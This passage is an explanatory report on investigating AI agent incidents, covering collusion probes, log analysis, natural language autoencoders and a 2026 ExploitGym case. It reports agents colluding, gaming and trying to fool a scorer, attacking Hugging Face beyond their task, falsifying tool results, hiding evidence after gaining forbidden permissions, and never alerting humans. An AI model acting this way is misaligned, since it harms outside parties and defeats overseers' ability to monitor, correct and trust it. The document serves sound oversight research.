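Agents can also start to collude without being told or trained to, much as Vaid's agents began to cheat after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Mohsin and Rahman tested their probe on recorded episodes of this kind, and its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance. A classifier based on word counts reached 0.89, because the agents discussed their collusion openly.

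In one of the environments Rose and colleagues tested, agents almost never put their coordination into words, so reading the text would work less well there. In 57% of the instructed committees' attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman built a classifier that used the option every agent had supported in every round, and it caught just 5% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate.

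It is therefore an open question whether a probe can detect collusion that agents develop by themselves. To answer it, researchers would need a prompt under which some groups collude and others don't, and enough runs of both kinds to train a probe. They would also have to score the agents before anyone proposes the scheme, because a later score could reflect only the proposal itself.

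## Reconstructing long runs and incidents

Suppose an airline finds that its refund agent paid a customer $400 at step 212 of a long run, against its policy. Nobody has prepared a matched pair of prompts or trained a probe for this case. The airline has a log of the run and, if it hosts the model itself, the weights. It has to use these to work out where the run went wrong and why.

### What a log can show

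Losing track of the task's state, which Chaduvula and colleagues found to be 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones, was one of six faults they looked for. GPT-5 read the logs of 50 airline tasks, carried out by an agent running on OpenAI's o4-mini, and marked the faults in each:

| Fault | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Losing track of the state | 53% | 19% |
| Straying from the user's intent | 63% | 42% |
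| Departing from the plan | 21% | 13% |
| Failing to notice or recover from an error | 68% | 68% |
| Choosing the wrong tool | 26% | 29% |
| Using a tool wrongly | 32% | 45% |

The percentages in the first row are 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones, although a separate summary of the runs gives 28 successes. With six faults and only 50 runs, chance could explain part of the difference. Agents used tools wrongly more often in successful runs than in failed ones. Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that these agents were attempting more complicated calls and could recover from their mistakes.

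Chaduvula and colleagues also analysed 33 web-browsing tasks from the AssistantBench benchmark. An agent running on GPT-4.1 completed two of them. GPT-5 marked a wrong choice of tool in 48% of the failures and in neither success. Chaduvula and colleagues describe this fault as decisive, but if successful runs had it as often as failed ones, there would still be a 27% chance that neither of the two successes would show it.

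They compared log-reading with feature attribution, the family of methods that includes SHAP. Attribution was stable on a simple program that sorts job advertisements into IT jobs and others. The ranking of influential words changed little when they altered the data slightly, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 means the same order. They conclude that attribution suits single predictions but cannot reliably diagnose failures in an agent's run.

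The experiment doesn't test that conclusion directly, because it never applied attribution to the agent's language model. It applied SHAP to a small model trained to predict success from the six fault labels. SHAP ranked straying from the user's intent (0.47) slightly above losing track of the state (0.42). Like the 2.7 ratio, this ranking is an average over many runs, so diagnosing a single run still requires reading its log.

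Suppose the refund agent paid because it relied on an out-of-date booking record. The log shows the old record, the update and the payment. If the log also includes the full context at every step, an investigator can check whether the update had dropped out before step 212. If the update was still in the context, the log can't show whether the model failed to retrieve it or retrieved it and gave it too little weight.

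The agent's written reasoning may help, but it isn't a reliable record of what drove the decision. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) cites experiments in which models acted on a misleading hint without mentioning it, and others in which models often gave the same answer after researchers cut their reasoning short. Rerunning step 212 without the old record would give better evidence, as in the replays that traced an action to one memory. To do this, the airline would have to restore its tools and databases to their state at the time.

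### Putting activations into words

Two recent methods use a language model to translate activations into ordinary language. They could help with cases like step 212 because the investigator doesn't need to have trained a probe for the right property in advance.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A researcher copies an activation from the model under study, inserts it into the oracle's input in place of a word, and adds a question, such as whether the model under study is about to refuse. Researchers train the oracle on activations paired with questions they can already answer. Oracles are limited in an investigation because somebody has to think of the question.

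A natural language autoencoder needs no question. Researchers at Anthropic built the method from two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation h in place of a word and writes a description of a few short fragments. The second, the reconstructor, contains only the layers up to the one that produced h. It reads the description, without seeing h, and produces an estimate ĥ. Training adjusts both copies to make the squared distance between h and ĥ as small as possible. The usual score is the share of variance explained:

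score = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the reconstructor gives an error of 3, the score is 0.7. For three Claude models, the scores were about 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective does not require the description to be readable, since the reconstructor could work equally well from a private code. To keep the descriptions in English, the researchers first trained both copies on Claude-written summaries of the text before each activation. They then penalised the verbaliser for drifting from that style.

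### Testing the descriptions

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) built tests that resemble an auditor's work and ran them on Qwen3-8B. One test measures whether descriptions of the model's activations can reveal information it has picked up but can't report. The researchers asked Qwen for the native language of an essay's writer, the period of a book and the age of a blogger. With almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, it answered more accurately from the descriptions than from the text. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better from the text alone, so descriptions would have less to add for such a model.

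The second test is closest to the question of why an agent did something. Qwen read 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each correct answer, then a 31st with the square beside a wrong answer. When Qwen got the last question wrong, Bazzani and Mossing removed the misleading square and asked again. Qwen then answered correctly in 438 cases, so the square had misled it, and gave the same wrong answer in another 438. A judge model read a description of the activation at the last square and estimated whether the square had misled Qwen.

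The judge's accuracy rose early in the autoencoder's training and then levelled off. None of the changes Bazzani and Mossing made to the method raised it further, although those changes affected the results of most of their other tests. They suggest that activations may carry little information about what the model would have done under a different prompt. They also cite an experiment by Karvonen and colleagues in which several activation-based methods, including this one, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour.

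This matters for incidents because explaining why the agent paid the $400 partly means finding out what would have stopped it. In the test with the squares, the researchers learned the right answer by changing the context and running the model again. If a description of one activation can't replace that experiment in a short test, it is unlikely to replace it at step 212 of a long run.

Descriptions may be more useful for catching an agent that has made something up. For their third test, Bazzani and Mossing wrote 62 clerical tasks that Qwen could not complete because some information was missing, and kept those in which it reliably invented the missing value without admitting it. Some descriptions of its activations in these tasks contained phrases such as "mock license records". The judge flagged descriptions of honest transcripts about 1% of the time. The results varied so much between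 training runs that Bazzani and Mossing didn't use this test to compare versions of the method.

### Long transcripts and false statements

Describing every token of a long run takes too much compute, because a transcript of three million tokens would need three million descriptions. Bazzani and Mossing therefore averaged the activations over windows of neighbouring tokens and described each average. With windows of 64 tokens, the same transcript needs about 47,000 descriptions.

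The best window width depends on how long the signal lasts. Averaging over w tokens reduces a signal present at only one of them to 1/w of its strength, but leaves a signal present at all of them at full strength. In one test on models trained to keep a secret word, the descriptions mentioned the word mostly at the start of the model's turn, and wider windows made it steadily harder to find. By contrast, invented passages became easier to detect as the window widened, until it was longer than the passage. An investigator who doesn't know what to look for would have to try several widths.

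The descriptions also contain false statements. One text announced a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. Its description correctly mentioned promoting Korean studies but placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago. To reduce such errors, Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for true claims and a penalty for false ones in the last 50 rounds of training, and accuracy improved substantially. When they applied the reward and penalty throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

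A judge can check claims about a text by reading it, but it has no such check for claims that the model is trying to hide something, which are the ones an investigator most wants to rely on. The better accuracy on claims about texts may or may not carry over to claims about hiding.

### Identifying a state and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that there is a more basic problem than errors of detail, because a description can contain enough to identify an activation while being wrong about what the activation does. In their example, a state is described as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to recover the activation from the list of words alone. The claim about softening bad news improves the score only if its wording moves the estimate ĥ closer to h, so a false claim about the state's purpose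 that moved ĥ equally close would score equally well.

The original experiments offer some support for this. When Anthropic's researchers deleted claims from descriptions, deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction most, followed by false claims related to the text, then unrelated false ones. Statements that are nearly right therefore help the reconstructor somewhat. All of these claims were about the text the model had read, so the experiment didn't test claims about the model's reasons. The rate of invented details also stayed flat during training.

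A description can still pass the manipulation test if researchers use it to change the model. They edit the description, run both versions through the reconstructor R, and steer the model with the difference:

steering vector = R(edited description) − R(original description)

In a rhyming couplet where the description included "rabbit", changing this to "mouse" made the model end the line with "mouse" about half the time. In another case, even numbers were described as "rewarded", and changing this to "penalized" changed the model's choices. Šekrst and Geld accept that these states affect behaviour, but they point out that the second result doesn't show that the model held a belief about rewards, because the vector may have worked like an extra line in the prompt.

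They make a similar point about whether a model believes it is being tested. Descriptions mentioned testing more often in evaluations than in ordinary use, and less often when researchers made the prompts more realistic. A state that responded only to how artificial a prompt looks would produce the same pattern, much as a deception probe may respond to an instruction to deceive.

Their argument shows that an explanation can have a high reconstruction score and still be wrong, but not that the explanations are usually wrong. Anthropic's researchers recommend treating them as hypotheses to check by other means. Šekrst and Geld reply that such checks are missing where they matter most, because nobody has an independent record of a model's hidden aims. That is true of aims in general, but an investigator can often check a narrower claim. For example, if a description suggests that an agent deleted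 a file to escape a monitor, the investigator can rerun the step without mentioning a monitor and see whether the agent still deletes the file.

### Cases from audits and system cards

In one Anthropic case, a model received a result from a rigged tool, ignored it and repeated its earlier answer. The transcript showed that the answer differed from the tool's result, but not why. Descriptions of the activations suggested that the model was using an answer it had already worked out, and a separate analysis of how features influenced one another confirmed this.

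In another case, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 treated an English-speaking user as Russian, although nothing in the prompt suggested it. The descriptions led researchers to translated prompts paired with untranslated replies in the training data. This comes close to passing the origin test, because it traces the behaviour past the activations to a fault in how the weights were trained.

Anthropic has also used the method in system cards, the reports it publishes about new models. Bazzani and Mossing summarise two such cases. In one, during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, researchers found activations that seemed to concern a grader, even though neither the prompt nor the output mentioned grading.

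In the second case, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to obtain permissions it was not supposed to have, then removed the evidence. Deleting files at the end of a task can be ordinary tidying. The descriptions presented the removal as an attempt to avoid detection and parts of the method as deliberately innocent-looking. They made concealment more likely than tidying, but the reconstruction score doesn't check claims about purpose. Running the task again with and without the prospect of inspection would have been a good test.

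### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skills. Each agent had to attack a practice program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another. About 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, whose systems were not part of the test.

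Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating. They published their findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Their evidence was more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. They also interviewed OpenAI's researchers.

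Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators could read only a small part of them. They gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in free computing credits. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding title, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that the model was lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed.

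Incomplete logs also limited what the researchers could learn. The roughly 285 transcripts they had on their first two visits covered only about 30% of the agents' activity. The larger set they received on their third visit showed that agents had falsified some of the tool results in their transcripts. To check this set, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the author of each. They found the exact action that produced 93 of them and a likely author for six more.

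### How the attack came about

According to Wijk and colleagues, the trouble began with tasks that had no solution. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the practice programs can't be attacked through the specified weakness. OpenAI, in its own technical report, gives a figure based on results: none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

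(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Within hours, the agents worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They didn't think this would be enough, because they had concluded from the published description of ExploitGym that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained the flag improperly. They began a large joint effort to fool this scorer, which led them to attack Hugging Face in the hope of finding information about how the scorer worked.

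OpenAI had not been using such a check, so the agents could have submitted the calculated flags and received full marks. A probe might have detected that an agent expected someone to inspect its transcript, but recognising that this expectation was wrong required knowing how OpenAI had configured the test.

The group's organisation is also visible only across many transcripts. One agent, which had taken over the work of the message board's founder, assigned tasks to hundreds of others, and they passed on parts of those tasks. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to that agent. Someone reading only one of those nine transcripts would not have known where the work came from.

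### What the agents wanted

To study motives, Wijk and colleagues had the analysis agents read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
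| General exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The counts in the top two rows are too close to show which reason mattered more. When the analysis agents had to choose a main motive, they chose the scorer for about 60 of the 100 and solutions or records for about 30. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack was mainly about understanding the scorer, but they didn't have time to inspect the labels in detail. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions online. The two accounts overlap, since a record of another agent's attempt could reveal both a solution and how the scorer treated it.

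The labels also describe what the agents wrote, which may not be why they acted. Researchers could test this more directly by telling some agents exactly how the scoring works and seeing whether they still join an attack. If the scorer was the main motive, most of them should not join. The test could be run with another model in a sealed copy of the environment.

The agents often wrote that what they were doing was outside their task. One gave its reasons as "task impossible, peers doing it" and continued. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and no agent that alerted one. The agents' behaviour resembles that of Vaid's agents, which cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, but the July records don't include a matched group of agents with impossible tasks and no message board.

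Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to end their own runs, so that others could learn how the scorer or the test environment worked. One agent promised to run such an experiment, then hesitated. Another pressed it to go ahead, arguing that it had little left to lose and that the result could save hundreds. In its reasoning, the first agent mentioned fairness, the value to others and its own poor prospects, and it appears to have gone ahead. Elsewhere it wrote that it should "obey collective". The text supports at least three explanations: concern for other agents, a calculation about its own score, and obedience to something that looked like an instruction.

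### Logs that agents can alter

At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contain tool results that agents had deliberately falsified. In one, a command that should have printed REAL appears to have printed SPOOFTEST. The agents were testing ways to make an improperly obtained flag look legitimate to the scorer. Every case that Wijk and colleagues found was a small and obvious trial, but a better forgery would be harder to find.

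An investigator who relies on logs has to assume they are accurate, but here the agents had a reason to change them and some ability to do so. Activations are harder to forge because they come from the network's own computation rather than a tool's report. An agent might still influence its activations through what it writes, but the investigators saw no attempts to manipulate even the written reasoning.

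### What the investigation left open

Wijk and colleagues worked from messages, transcripts and interviews. OpenAI describes reviewing reasoning, actions and outputs from millions of runs in training and testing. Neither group lists activations among its evidence. The investigators could not query the internal research model that ran about 95% of the agents in the attack, so they couldn't repeat a decision with one message removed or compare the model's behaviour with and without the message board.

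Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded several questions, including how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. It covered only events up to 13 July, although agents compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems after that. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and it withheld some details of how it had trained the model. Shortly before this investigation began, METR had called for deeper studies of serious incidents that would cover the motives involved and how training produced them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

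OpenAI's report partly explains the role of training. In one of the training runs behind the internal model, attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems became more common over time, and some of these attempts had earned rewards. In one task, an agent had to give a post a particular time, but the interface had no such setting. The agent gained control of the machine, changed the time and received a positive reward. OpenAI also trains its models to work together through an official tool, and believes this led them to improvise other channels. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level during training, but serious cases increased sharply.

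This plausibly explains how the tendency got into the weights, but the evidence comes from trends within one training history. Testing this explanation directly would require training a comparable model without those rewards.

The scaffold also affected the model's behaviour. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked systems outside its task during ExploitGym. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software that accompany OpenAI's public products. The training history may explain why the model was inclined to break out, but the experiments show that this inclination also depends strongly on the scaffold.

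Internal evidence about the July attack may still be recoverable. Anyone with the model's weights and a saved context can recompute the activations, even if nobody stored them at the time. The falsified tool results wouldn't prevent this, because the agents saw the same results that appear in their transcripts. Gaps would be a bigger problem, since resets of the test environment erased parts of many runs.

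A researcher could use the recomputed activations to test whether, when an agent agreed to sacrifice its run, the model treated the other agent's message as it treats a user's instruction. Patching activations between the two kinds of message would show whether any resemblance affects the decision. The transcripts still exist, but OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted the model, and the company's own researchers cannot access it.
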